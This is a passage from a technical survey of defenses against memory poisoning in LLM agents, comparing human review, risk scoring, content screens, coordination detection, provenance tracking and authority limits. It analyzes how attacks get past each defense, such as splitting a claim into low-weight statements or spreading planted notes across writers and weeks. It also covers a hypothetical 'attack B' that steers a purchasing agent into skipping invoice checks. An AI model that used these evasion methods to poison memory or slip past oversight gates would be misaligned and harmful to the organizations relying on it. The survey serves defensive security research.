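An operator who relies on user review should therefore measure how often users refuse false entries. With the staff's knowledge, the operator could mix 100 harmless false entries into the approval requests over several weeks and count the refusals. If users refused 60, the true refusal rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The operator would have to delete the approved test entries afterwards. The result would apply only to the types of false entry tested, so a high refusal rate for wrong phone numbers would be weak evidence that users would catch attack B.

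### Reviewing only some writes

Most of an agent's notes are dull and harmless, so several proposals ask the user to review only the others. Rehberger suggests that once a chat contains material from an untrusted source, the assistant should ask for confirmation before any sensitive action, including a memory write. Schneider proposes blocking the write until the user approves it, but he places this after simpler measures such as recording where each entry came from.

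Faizan's proposal is more detailed. A program gives each new entry a risk score before the agent stores it, and the entry's source influences the score. The program adds further points as follows:

- 30 points if the text tries to control future behavior, with phrases such as "from now on"
- 30 points if it introduces a contact, web domain or supplier that the organization has not dealt with before
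- 40 points if it contradicts an entry already in memory
- 20 points if it concerns a sensitive subject, such as payments, suppliers or security contacts

The system can reject a high-scoring entry, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. It always holds an entry that contradicts an existing one for confirmation, so it can't silently replace the old one. "ABC Travel Support" would get at least 80 points for its wording, unknown name and subject, and 120 if the memory already contained the real provider.

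Such rules can save a lot of time. Suppose 15 of the agent's 50 daily notes come from outside documents, and three of those concern payments or security contacts. At two minutes per note, checking only those three takes six minutes a day instead of the half hour needed for all 15, which leaves time to open the original document and look up the supplier.

The saving is smallest in a purchasing department, where attack B takes place. Most notes there come from suppliers' documents and many concern payments, so a rule that selects such notes might select nearly all of them. A rule based on the total score can select too few. Each of attack B's statements gets 20 points for its subject and perhaps a few for its source, so all five would probably pass under the 50-point cutoff in Faizan's simulation, which uses a simpler set of rules.

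The company could improve its chances by writing its most important rules into memory before the agent starts learning. If one of those rules is that every invoice needs a check, a later note that this supplier's invoices don't need one gets 40 more points for contradicting it. The remark that three invoices matched their orders doesn't get those points, because it contradicts nothing in memory.

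An attacker can also make an entry appear to come from the user. The text behind a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as part of the user's prompt, so reviewing only outside material would miss it unless the assistant treats prompts from links as outside material. The script in the MemoryTrap test bypassed the assistant. Selective review therefore depends on reliable source labels and automatic screening that detects contradictions even when the wording differs.

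Sorting a month's notes by supplier might help more than scoring them one at a time. If the agent's 1,100 monthly notes cover 100 suppliers, that is an average of 11 each, so attack B's five statements about one supplier would not be an unusual number. But someone reading all 11 together could ask whether the department really treats that supplier differently. This approach has the same drawback as a one-month quarantine.

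### Who should review, and what

The best argument for human review is that some facts aren't in any data an automatic check can consult. A program can't determine whether a user has become a vegetarian, or whether a department agreed on a new supplier in a meeting. The lesson about test orders in Snowflake's demonstration needed a human reviewer for the same reason. Idan Habler of Cisco, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, argues that companies should govern an agent's memory as strictly as passwords and user identities, with explicit authorization and an expiry date. An expiry date would limit how long a planted entry can do harm, but someone would have to renew the legitimate entries.

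However, agents can increase the number of entries they write to memory far more easily than a company can add reviewers. If employees approve entries out of habit, the requests interrupt their work and give the company little protection. The company may also blame an employee for approving a false entry that the employee could not have recognized. Anthropic's view that users must vet their packages raises the same difficulty, because few users can inspect every package that a coding agent offers to install.

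Some of this load is avoidable, because the person whose agent makes the note is often the wrong reviewer. An employee in purchasing may not know whether a supplier's bank details have changed, but the accounts manager can call the supplier and ask. If the company sent that manager only proposed changes to payment details and payment rules, the manager might get a few each week and could check each one properly. Attackers would need to deceive someone with independent information, which is much harder than wording a note carefully. Honest suppliers would have to wait a day or two for a change to take effect.

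This arrangement would stop a false bank account number, but not necessarily attack B. None of the five statements proposes changing a rule, so the accounts manager would have nothing to approve until the agent was about to skip the check.

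## Screening an agent's memory writes for plausible false entries

Users can't check every note that an agent saves, so some memory systems screen each one automatically. A screen can often detect a hostile instruction or a leaked password by its wording. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested such a screen on sentences that were false but otherwise ordinary.

### Three false memories per question

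The screen is part of Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. The test used LongMemEval, an established benchmark that hides the answer to each question in about 50 sessions of chat history. Karunanidhi stored each exchange as one memory, so each question had a store of roughly 250 memories. Aegis retrieved the 15 that best matched the question, and a language model had to answer from those alone or decline.

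For 120 of the questions, another model invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it. For example, one user had 20 playlists on a music service, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The exchanges contained no instructions, but they reused the key words of the question. The 360 planted memories made up 1.2% of all memories.

Aegis screens a new memory in up to four stages. It checks the format, searches for passwords and personal data, applies rules that match common hostile instructions, and has a language model classify anything from an untrusted source. It accepted all 360 planted memories, and the share of the 120 questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The planted memories averaged three per question and took up 20% of the retrieved text, or three places in 15, so Aegis must have retrieved nearly all of them.

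This attack was weak because the attacker wrote everything in one attempt and never adjusted it. But the attacker knew the questions in advance, which is plausible for an assistant with a narrow purpose. A stranger attacking a general assistant would have to guess them.

### Why the screen accepted everything

The same screen works reasonably well on the attacks it was built for. It caught 83.2% of hostile instructions in a benchmark of poisoned tool outputs and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The 1.5% in the paper's abstract is the false-alarm rate without the language model, when the screen caught only 62.0% of the instructions.

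The number 15 looks no more suspicious than the number 20. Karunanidhi argues that a screen generally can't recognize a false statement from its text, because it would need information from another source. The memory store could supply some of that information, since an earlier memory records 20. But a contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong, and the number may have changed, since people delete playlists. In LongMemEval, 78 of the 500 questions test whether a system detects that a fact has changed, and a screen that rejected every contradiction would fail many of them.

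More training doesn't solve the problem either. Dash and colleagues tried it with MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 memory attacks and 2,997 harmless inputs. Retraining the PIGuard detector on memory poisoning raised its detection rate for weak-signal attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.33% to 5.33%. Adapting PromptArmor, the best of the off-the-shelf screens, did not improve its detection of these attacks and raised its false alarm rate to 2.67%.

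MPBench also includes fabricated records of successful past tasks, which agents stored more often than invented facts. OpenClaw stored 31.67% of these records and HERMES 73.33%. Attack B's remark that the last three invoices matched their orders resembles such a record, so the attack may succeed more often than the rates for invented facts suggest. The attacker also got an unwanted step into a reusable HERMES procedure in 58.33% of attempts. Each time the procedure runs without an error, HERMES treats the step as confirmed and may build later revisions around it.

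Dash and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest defense, precise rules about what an agent may store. If a company allowed its purchasing agent to store prices and delivery dates but nothing about how to check invoices, the agent would have no reason to save most of attack B's statements. It would also not learn about real exceptions, so an employee would have to enter those by hand.

### Ranking memories by their source

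Aegis has another gate at retrieval. It ranks memories by a score that combines their similarity to the question with trust in the channel they came through:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + smaller terms

Trust is 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool outputs, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The default weights are *w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15. With other terms equal, a planted memory outranks a genuine one if its advantage in similarity exceeds

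0.7 × *w*ₜ/*w*ₛ = 0.7 × 0.15/0.60 = 0.175

The planted memories had an advantage of 0.32 because they copied the wording of the questions, so the ranking had no detectable benefit. The model answered 38 questions correctly instead of 36. If the ranking had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 80% of the time (*p* = 0.80).

Karunanidhi then raised *w*ₜ to 0.35 and lowered *w*ₛ to 0.45, so a planted memory needed an advantage of 0.544. This raised the number of correct answers to 57, still far below the original 102. In another version of the test, about a fifth of the memories were harmless, irrelevant exchanges that also carried the untrusted label. Accuracy there rose from 31.7% to 70.0%, partly because the ranking removed irrelevant text along with the planted memories.

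The heavier weight sharply reduced accuracy when useful information came from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi labeled the memories containing the true answers as untrusted and planted no false ones. With source ranking, Aegis retrieved no memory that contained an answer, and the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The penalty for an untrusted source was 0.245 points, while similarity could add at most 0.45, so any moderately relevant trusted memory ranked higher.

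That test was an extreme case, but a purchasing department comes close to it, because its agent gets much of the information it needs from suppliers' documents. A weight heavy enough to suppress attack B would suppress those documents too.

Karunanidhi suggests capping how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but has not built such a cap. With a cap of three memories out of 15, at most three of attack B's five statements could reach the agent at once. Honest notes from suppliers would count toward the same three, so false statements could displace them. The cap would also need source labels that survive laundering.

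### A low attack success rate in a useless memory

Most studies of memory poisoning report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim. An agent that stores nothing would score a perfect 0%. The rate also doesn't measure harm to a user when nobody is attacking, as in the test where the heavier weight hid the true answers. Karunanidhi therefore measures how many questions the agent still answers correctly, with and without an attack.

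Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, encountered this problem with an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker was an ordinary user who tried to make the agent consult one patient's record instead of another's. The defense gave each proposed memory a trust score between 0 and 1, lowering it for dangerous code, irrelevance to the question and phrases typical of the attack. It also checked answers against known correct ones, which a real hospital would seldom have.

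With GPT-4o-mini as both the agent and the guard, the defense rejected all 23 memories it considered, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 memories, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. All 82 had a trust score of 1.0, so no stricter threshold could have separated the poisoned entries from the harmless ones. Both models are old, and a current one might judge better. But the guard was measuring the model's confidence in an entry, and a model can be as confident in a well-worded false entry as in a true one.

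The defense also lowers a memory's trust as it ages, which could help against a slow attack. If trust halves every two weeks and the agent ignores anything below 0.5, a statement that starts at 1.0 lasts 14 days. Attack B's five statements arrive over a month, so only two or three would be in use at once. Honest notes would lose trust too, so someone would have to renew them, as with an expiry date.

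Sunil and colleagues also found that genuine memories can protect an agent. The attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the store was empty, but only about 7% of the time when it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient. Retrieving ten memories per question instead of three brought the success rate back up to 38%.

Karunanidhi's stores held about 250 genuine memories per question but gave little protection, probably because the planted entries repeated the question's own words and so matched it closely. In the hospital test, the planted entries mentioned a second patient's number, which made them less similar to a plain question about the first patient. An operator therefore can't rely on a large store to protect against an attacker who can predict what users will ask.

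### Harmless statements that combine

Each of Karunanidhi's planted memories was false on its own, but attack B's statements may all be true. The closest published test is *MemPoison* by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of 1,227 cases run on ten language models and three types of memory. Some cases use a single harmful record. Others spread the harm over several records that each look plausible. In one example, the attacker mentions on separate occasions that a company has two systems for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and that it is at a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. A third group uses a record that has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly financial report.

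Gao and colleagues measured how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted:

| Defense | Single harmful record | Several plausible records | Record that waits for a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model as judge before storage | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Ranking by source reliability | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
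| Combination of three defenses | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the single-record attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only a little over half of the multi-record ones. Source ranking did almost nothing against single-record attacks, yet it was the best individual defense against multi-record attacks. An attack that needs every record fails if retrieval leaves one out. If each record has a 70% chance of being retrieved, independently of the others, an attack that needs three records retrieves them all only 34% of the time, and one that needs five does so 17% of the time.

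Under defenses that screen records before storage, 38.59% of the attacks that used several records got into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve all the pieces. When the agent did retrieve them all, the attacks worked in 83.6% of cases. Attack B's statements are more likely to be retrieved together, because they all concern one supplier's invoices and a question about such an invoice would match them all.

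Attack B would probably also be harder to screen than these cases. In the software example, one record contains the attacker's address, which a check could compare with a list of approved addresses. Attack B's statements don't need to contain anything like that. But the attack works only if the agent draws the wrong conclusion by itself, and the benchmark doesn't show how often it would.

To confirm that the planted records caused the wrong answers, Gao and colleagues removed them and repeated the questions. When they removed all the pieces of a combined attack, 88.9% of the wrong answers became correct. An operator could use the same test to look for unknown attacks, but would not know which memories to remove. Fifteen retrieved memories contain 3,003 groups of five, and testing each group requires another run of the agent. Removing memories by author or by document would take far fewer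 runs, if the agent has recorded where each memory came from.

### Comparing what related memories lead to

*A-MemGuard* (2025) describes a defense that compares the related memories an agent retrieves. It works out the reasoning that each memory leads to and flags any that departs from the rest. It then saves each detected failure as a "lesson" in a separate store, which the agent consults before later actions. *A-MemGuard* reports that this cut attack success rates by over 95% with little harm to normal use.

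An attacker who knows about the comparison can try to plant enough entries to form the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks with few planted entries but fails when an attacker fills the store with forged entries that agree with each other. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested a defense of the same general type and reports that it failed against ordinary-looking forgeries from a component with permission to write to memory, such as a hijacked plugin. Both papers propose competing defenses, which creates an incentive to find weaknesses, but the weakness they describe follows from the method's assumption that most related memories are genuine.

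An attacker needs a majority only among the retrieved memories. If an agent retrieves seven memories about a supplier's invoices, four planted ones are enough, even if the store contains thousands of genuine memories on other subjects. A comparison also needs at least two memories. *MemForm* (2026) tests an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when there is only one record.

Attack B might pass this defense without a majority. None of its five statements, such as the remark that three invoices matched their orders, would alone give the agent a reason to skip checking the next invoice. Each line of reasoning would therefore end with the agent checking the invoice, and the defense would find no disagreement. The agent could still read all five statements together and conclude that the check is unnecessary. Nobody appears to have tested A-MemGuard on this kind of attack, but comparing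 separate conclusions is poorly suited to detecting it.

The comparison also takes computation every time the agent uses its memory, and more when it retrieves more memories. *MEMSAD* (2026) proposes an anomaly detector that instead checks each entry once, before storage, in about 2 milliseconds. The paper suggests using both methods, but did not test A-MemGuard because its code was not public at the time. Like other outlier filters, the detector would probably accept attack B's ordinary-looking statements.

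### Looking for signs of coordination

Another approach ignores what the memories say and examines who wrote them and when. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, calculate three numbers for each group of *k* memories that an agent retrieves:

- **Timing:** the share of all pairs that were written within a set interval of each other
- **Writers:** 1 − (number of different writers)/*k*
- **Context:** the largest share of memories with the same context tag, such as the same session

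In the MemShield example, an agent retrieves four memories. One writer planted three of them within seconds of each other in the same session, and the fourth came from an encyclopedia. Three of the six pairs of memories are close in time, a ratio of 0.5. The four memories have two writers, also a ratio of 0.5, and three of the four share a session, a ratio of 0.75. A statistical model combines these ratios into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the group without running a language model. If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges each memory separately.

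In tests with four language models, MemShield caught 99% of the poisoned groups, while the judge alone caught 38%. Deshmukh and Das write in their conference abstract that false alarms stayed within a mathematical limit of about 8.2%, but the slides report an average of 9.6%. The limit covers only the judge, and the test for coordination adds more false alarms. At 9.6%, an agent that consults its memory 100 times a day would trigger nearly ten false alarms a day.

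Deshmukh and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to avoid detection. Changing writers reduced the share of poisoned groups that MemShield caught to 73%, and spreading the entries over time reduced it to 87%. When an attacker avoided all three signs, MemShield caught only 47%. Deshmukh and colleagues consider that last case equivalent to a single-entry attack, which MemShield isn't designed to detect.

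Attack B naturally avoids all three signs. Its statements arrive in five documents over a month, and the agent reads them in different sessions. If the attacker uses a different name for each document, the writers don't overlap either. If the system instead records the agent as the writer of every note, all notes have the same writer, so overlap can't distinguish the false notes from the honest ones.

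Genuine notes can look more coordinated than an attack. If an employee dictates four notes after a meeting and the agent later retrieves them together, the timing and context values are both 1 and the writer value is 0.75. All three are at least as high as in the poisoning example, so MemShield would flag the notes at the same threshold. An operator could use examples of such notes to set the threshold, but raising it would also let through more of the coordinated attacks.

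### The cost in normal use

Agents handle far more legitimate data than poisoned data, so small harms from screening each item add up. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this harm for simple versions of four defenses when nobody was attacking. An agent read the first 150 turns of five long conversations and then answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran every test three times with the same language model.

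| Defense | False alarms | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns for hostile phrases | none in 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Check that the text came from the user | none in 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Language model that screens each turn before storage | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Language model that judges each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |
| All four together | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of memories | 4.5% |

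None of the defenses measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers. Accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points with the defense that judged retrieved memories, but the margin of error ran from −2.6 to +3.8, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

That defense still withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. Reviewers examined 50 of the withheld memories and found only two whose content justified withholding them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. The agent usually had enough other information. In a real deployment, some questions will depend on a single memory, and losing it would hardly change the average accuracy.

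The defense judged each memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from. Bhowmik suggests providing both, which would take more tokens. The defense also judged a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, so the same mistake could affect several questions.

An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points for this defense. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from answering the questions with a different language model. An operator should therefore change nothing else when testing a new gate.

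A poorly chosen filter can interfere much more with an agent's normal work. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the combination of three defenses lowered accuracy on clean tasks only from 94.40% to 93.77%, but a standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability lowered it to 61.28%. Karunanidhi found that two widely used detectors flagged 42.8% of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. Such a detector could block some of the ordinary notes an agent tries to save about its company's security.

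Bhowmik's results may understate how much useful information the screening would block in a purchasing department. The conversations contained no outside documents, and the check on where text came from treated every turn as the user's own, so it could never flag anything. In a purchasing department, the same check would block most of what the agent is meant to learn.

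## Recording where a memory came from and limiting what it may authorize

An operator can decide in advance what an entry from a given source may cause, instead of judging whether the entry looks bad. A note from a stranger's web page might be good enough to answer a question about delivery times, but not to choose who receives a payment. This limit restricts only what the agent may do because of outside documents, whereas a heavy source weight in ranking hides them.

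### Labels that follow the data

The general method is information-flow control. A system labels data where it enters, passes the label on to everything derived from it, and checks the label before any consequential action. Take an agent that pays invoices:

1. The agent reads a web page that gives a new bank account for a supplier. The system labels the text "external".
2. The agent summarizes the page and saves a note with the account number.
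3. Three weeks later, a user asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent retrieves the note.
4. The agent proposes a payment to that account.

Without a label, laundering occurs in step 2. If the system copies the page's label to the note, the label shows that the payee came from outside, so a gate at step 4 can refuse the payment or ask the user, whether or not the account number looks suspicious.

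*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often laundering occurs when a language model summarizes what an agent has read. One test used tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. A small model rewrote outside content as apparent user history or an established procedure in 99% of cases. Only 8.3% of the attacks caused the harmful action, so a count of successful attacks would have missed most of the laundered notes.

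Their defense limits each claim in a note to the authority of its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min[authority(source 1), …, authority(source *n*)]

The authority levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. An agent may look something up with external authority, but it needs user-confirmed authority to buy something, change a password or send an email. The software keeps the label in a separate field that the model can't edit. Mentioning the source in the note's text did not help. In one test without the gate, 96.7% of attacks succeeded with notes that mentioned their source, and 86.7% with ordinary notes.

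With the gate and correct labels, none of the 96 attacks in an AgentDojo test succeeded, and all 24 legitimate actions went through. But each legitimate action had a recorded user confirmation, so the test couldn't measure how often the gate would block legitimate actions without one. When 20% of the source labels were missing, the gate still stopped every attack but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

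### How MemLineage tracks an entry's ancestors

A system can pass on the right label only if it has a record of what a new note was based on. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory store that keeps this record. Each writer, such as the user or the agent, signs its entries with a secret key, so the system can detect a forged or altered entry. A log stores a digital fingerprint of every entry, and deleting an entry leaves a marker, so nobody can rewrite the history without detection.

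Such records can show that an entry has changed, but not whether it is harmful, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out. A laundered note passes these checks because the agent wrote and signed it.

MemLineage therefore also keeps a graph of influences. When the agent writes an entry, the system records the entries in its context as "parents". Each parent has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry. Every entry also has a risk level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external. The new entry takes the highest level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold θ:

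level(new entry) = max level(parent), over all parents with *w* > θ

Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the gate checks the entries that mention the action's details. If any of these entries has level 2 or 3, the gate can refuse the action or ask the user. It can also remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace a suspect detail with one from a trusted source, such as the payee on a verified bill.

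Ouyang and Hou scripted three attacks. Signatures alone stopped the one in which the attacker had no valid key. The full MemLineage system stopped all three and allowed all four scripted legitimate workflows. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would work in practice. In a test with live models, an agent summarized an outside document and read the summary in a later session. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful tool call in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage.

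An agent may still fail to complete the user's task when a defense blocks the attack. In six AgentDojo banking tests with a deliberately gullible agent, every attack succeeded without a defense and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when the gate refused payments, the same as with no defense, and four when the gate replaced suspect details. In another set of tests, 13 legitimate actions involved a mix of trusted and untrusted information. A gate that labeled the whole context blocked all 13, and one that checked each detail separately blocked four.

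The influence weights are the weak point. The simplest setting gives every entry in the context a weight of 1, which preserves all the recorded labels but marks many harmless notes as untrusted. A second language model can estimate the weights more finely, but its estimates can also cause a label to be lost. Ouyang and Hou simulated a model whose estimates fall by 30% with each rewrite, from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold θ at 0.3, the external label survives four rewrites and disappears on the fifth, because an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. An attacker could therefore benefit from waiting while an agent repeatedly condenses its notes.

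Applying the threshold to each parent separately also gives an attacker a reason to split a claim into several statements. Suppose the agent condenses attack B's five statements into one summary and the second model gives each statement a weight of 0.2. None exceeds the threshold θ of 0.3, so the summary counts as trusted although it rests entirely on outside documents. Ouyang and Hou confirmed that an external parent with a weight of 0.2 gets past the gate at this threshold. The operator could set θ to 0 or compare it with the total weight of all untrusted parents, but the system would then mark more harmless notes as untrusted.

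An agent may also fail to record any parent for an entry. Ouyang and Hou's stricter rule blocks any sensitive action based on an entry without recorded parents. By their analysis, it would also block one of the four legitimate workflows, the one in which the user had saved an instruction to send an email.

### Authority tied to the original source

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an entry's authority should not depend on anything an attacker can alter. Let *D*(*x*) be the authority that a defense gives to an item *x*, and let *T* be any series of changes the attacker can cause without genuine consent from a trusted source. The defense is non-malleable if

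*D*(*T*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*) for every *x* and *T*

None of the three kinds of change that Louck considers can increase an item's authority. The agent may summarize the item in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it in its output, or the attacker may plant several copies so that the claim appears to have independent support.

Louck's system labels each item on arrival according to the channel it came through. Everything derived from the item inherits the label, including the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. An untrusted payee can receive a payment only if at least two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the payee, or if the user approves the payment. The approval is valid once, for that payee and amount.

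Louck checked the rule with a program that explores every state a small model of the system can reach. The model had three memory slots, up to two sessions and two required confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted item caused a consequential action without the required confirmations or approval. The program did find successful attacks when the gate relied on an item's text or on an influence record that the attacker could break, and when the system did not fix labels on arrival. Louck extends the safety argument to any number of memories and sessions partly by hand, and leaves a full machine-checked proof to future work.

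The proof assumes that every item gets the correct label on arrival, that the confirming sources are independent, and that the attacker can't control the user's approvals. A real system also has to identify which memory supplied the payee, which is hard when a language model combines several texts.

Louck then compared five approaches on eight language models:

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
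|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Record of influences | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Authority tied to the original source | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The drawback of Louck's system, shown in the last column, is that the user has to approve any other legitimate action that rests on outside information. Louck did not measure how often this would happen in a real company.

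Louck criticizes MemLineage because an attacker who misleads the model that estimates influence can make an untrusted entry count as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that risk. But the 47% in the table comes from Louck's simplified rule, not from MemLineage's code, and depends on the assumption that summarizing breaks the link to the source. In MemLineage's simplest setting, the link survives as long as the system records what was in the context. Louck also claims that MemLineage gives legitimate untrusted information no way to lead to an action, which overlooks the option of asking the user to approve the action.

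In Louck's tests, a stricter influence rule made the gate refuse every action of unclear origin, including legitimate ones. This stopped all the attacks that used the agent's own summaries, but 74% of the attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded.

### Limiting how much a source can change a belief

An agent can also do harm by believing something false, even if it takes no action. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, limits how strongly each source can change what an agent believes. The memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each new report has a reliability

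*r* = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording therefore can't raise a report's reliability above the cap for its source. Without the cap, confidently worded false reports received an average reliability of 0.96.

If a fact has two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the reported value by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the source's assumed reliability. At *r* = 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so repeating a false claim makes it less believable. At 0.5 the factor is 1 and repetition has no effect. Above 0.5, an attacker can make a false claim believed by repeating it enough times. For example, four trusted reports with *r* = 0.9 give the true value odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If the attacker's source is capped at 0.6, each false report multiplies the odds of the false value by 1.5, so the attacker needs 22 reports to overturn the belief.

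In Singh's simulation, 50 false reports capped at 0.2 never overturned a belief supported by four trusted reports. The false reports always overturned it when the memory kept the latest or most frequent value instead. The defense held for caps up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. But by the published formula, the safe cap is 1/*n* for a fact with *n* possible values, so an attacker might weaken the defense by first reporting several invented values.

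The cap also suppresses true corrections. When one came from a source capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. When the attacker sent false reports through a trusted tool, the attack succeeded every time. To prevent this, the system would have to trace each report to its original source, which Singh has not implemented.

### Attack B against a limit on authority

All five statements in Attack B come from outside documents. However harmless they look, a conclusion drawn from them has only external authority, and five external statements have no more authority than one. The attacker gains nothing by spreading them over a month or publishing them under several names, as long as the system keeps the labels.

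The attacker would have to deceive or take over a trusted source instead. When Louck's tests required two confirmations, no attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Two compromised sources from the same organization would also have passed a simple count of sources, but Louck's system counts them as one and blocked those attacks.

However, a gate that checks only the payee and the amount would miss attack B. The supplier is real and the bank account may be correct, but the notes affect whether the agent checks the invoice before paying. The company therefore needs a rule that a payment requires a completed check, which only someone like the accounts manager can waive. Then no number of outside notes can authorize skipping the check. But someone has to anticipate each action that needs such protection. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their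 tests do not fully cover chains of low-risk actions that add up to serious harm.

The attacker can also work through an honest employee. If an employee reads the documents and tells the agent that this supplier's invoices don't need checking, the claim carries a user's authority. Or the employee may ask the agent whether an invoice needs checking, get the wrong answer and make the payment themselves. Louck's system shows where an answer's information came from but does not block the answer. Answers remained easy to bias under every defense in the tests. A cap like Singh's would do little against this, because the statements in attack B need not contradict anything in memory.

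### Label creep

Under the rule of the least trusted source, combining notes can only reduce their authority. Suppose 15 of an agent's 50 daily notes come from outside documents, and each summary draws on ten notes at random. The chance that all ten are free of outside content is about 0.7¹⁰, or 3%, so about 97% of the summaries would count as untrusted. The gate would then block much of the agent's work or repeatedly require the user's approval. Researchers call this gradual spread of restrictive labels "label creep."

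Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents, without using a language model. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data can spread by the same rule. Connecting agents directly reduced the spread because less information passed through intermediaries. When four of 20 tool calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central agent put about five percentage points more of the calls under a sensitive label than the ideal layout did. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the spread. Similarly, a company could let one agent read suppliers' documents and another, which never sees them, make payments. Even the ideal layout did not eliminate label creep, however.

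A system can also label pieces of information smaller than a whole session. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory separately instead of giving the whole session its worst label. This keeps unrelated notes from inheriting that label, but it doesn't help with a summary that mixes sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) mentions a method that identifies the messages that influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without receiving the other messages.

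*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affect each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. With an agent built on an 8-billion-weight model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but also dropped necessary ones in 3.9% of episodes. If an attacker had a 3.9% chance of losing the label on each attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 55% of the time. The real chance may be much lower, because Sightline kept the labels in almost all attack cases.

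*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. An accounts manager who has confirmed a new bank account listed in a supplier's document could endorse the account for payments without endorsing the rest of the document. Like any other human review, endorsement is vulnerable to approval fatigue.

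### What provenance can do for model weights

An operator can use provenance to choose training data, for example by excluding conversations in which an agent read outside documents. They can also record which ratings went into each checkpoint, so developers can trace a fault later. But training combines all the items into the same weights, and no individual weight is labeled with a particular rating.

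If an operator applied the rule of the least trusted source to a whole model, one untrusted training item would make the model and everything it wrote untrusted. Nearly every chat assistant would then be untrusted, because developers train them on public web text. Ouyang and Hou avoid this problem by assuming that the weights are trustworthy. They acknowledge that a model backdoored by an attacker could write a harmful note from trusted inputs, and that MemLineage would detect nothing wrong with the note's ancestors.

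An adapter could carry a label because it is separate from the main model. If a developer trained one on a single customer's feedback, the system could refuse to make payments while that adapter was loaded. The label would have to cover the whole adapter, though, so a few untrusted conversations would restrict everything the adapter had learned from that customer.

Source labels would not stop attack A, because its 250 ratings come from ordinary user accounts and so have the same label as honest ratings. Requiring a trusted source to confirm each rating would have the same drawback as keeping only the ratings that a judge model agrees with.

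## Undoing a poisoned update in weights and in memory

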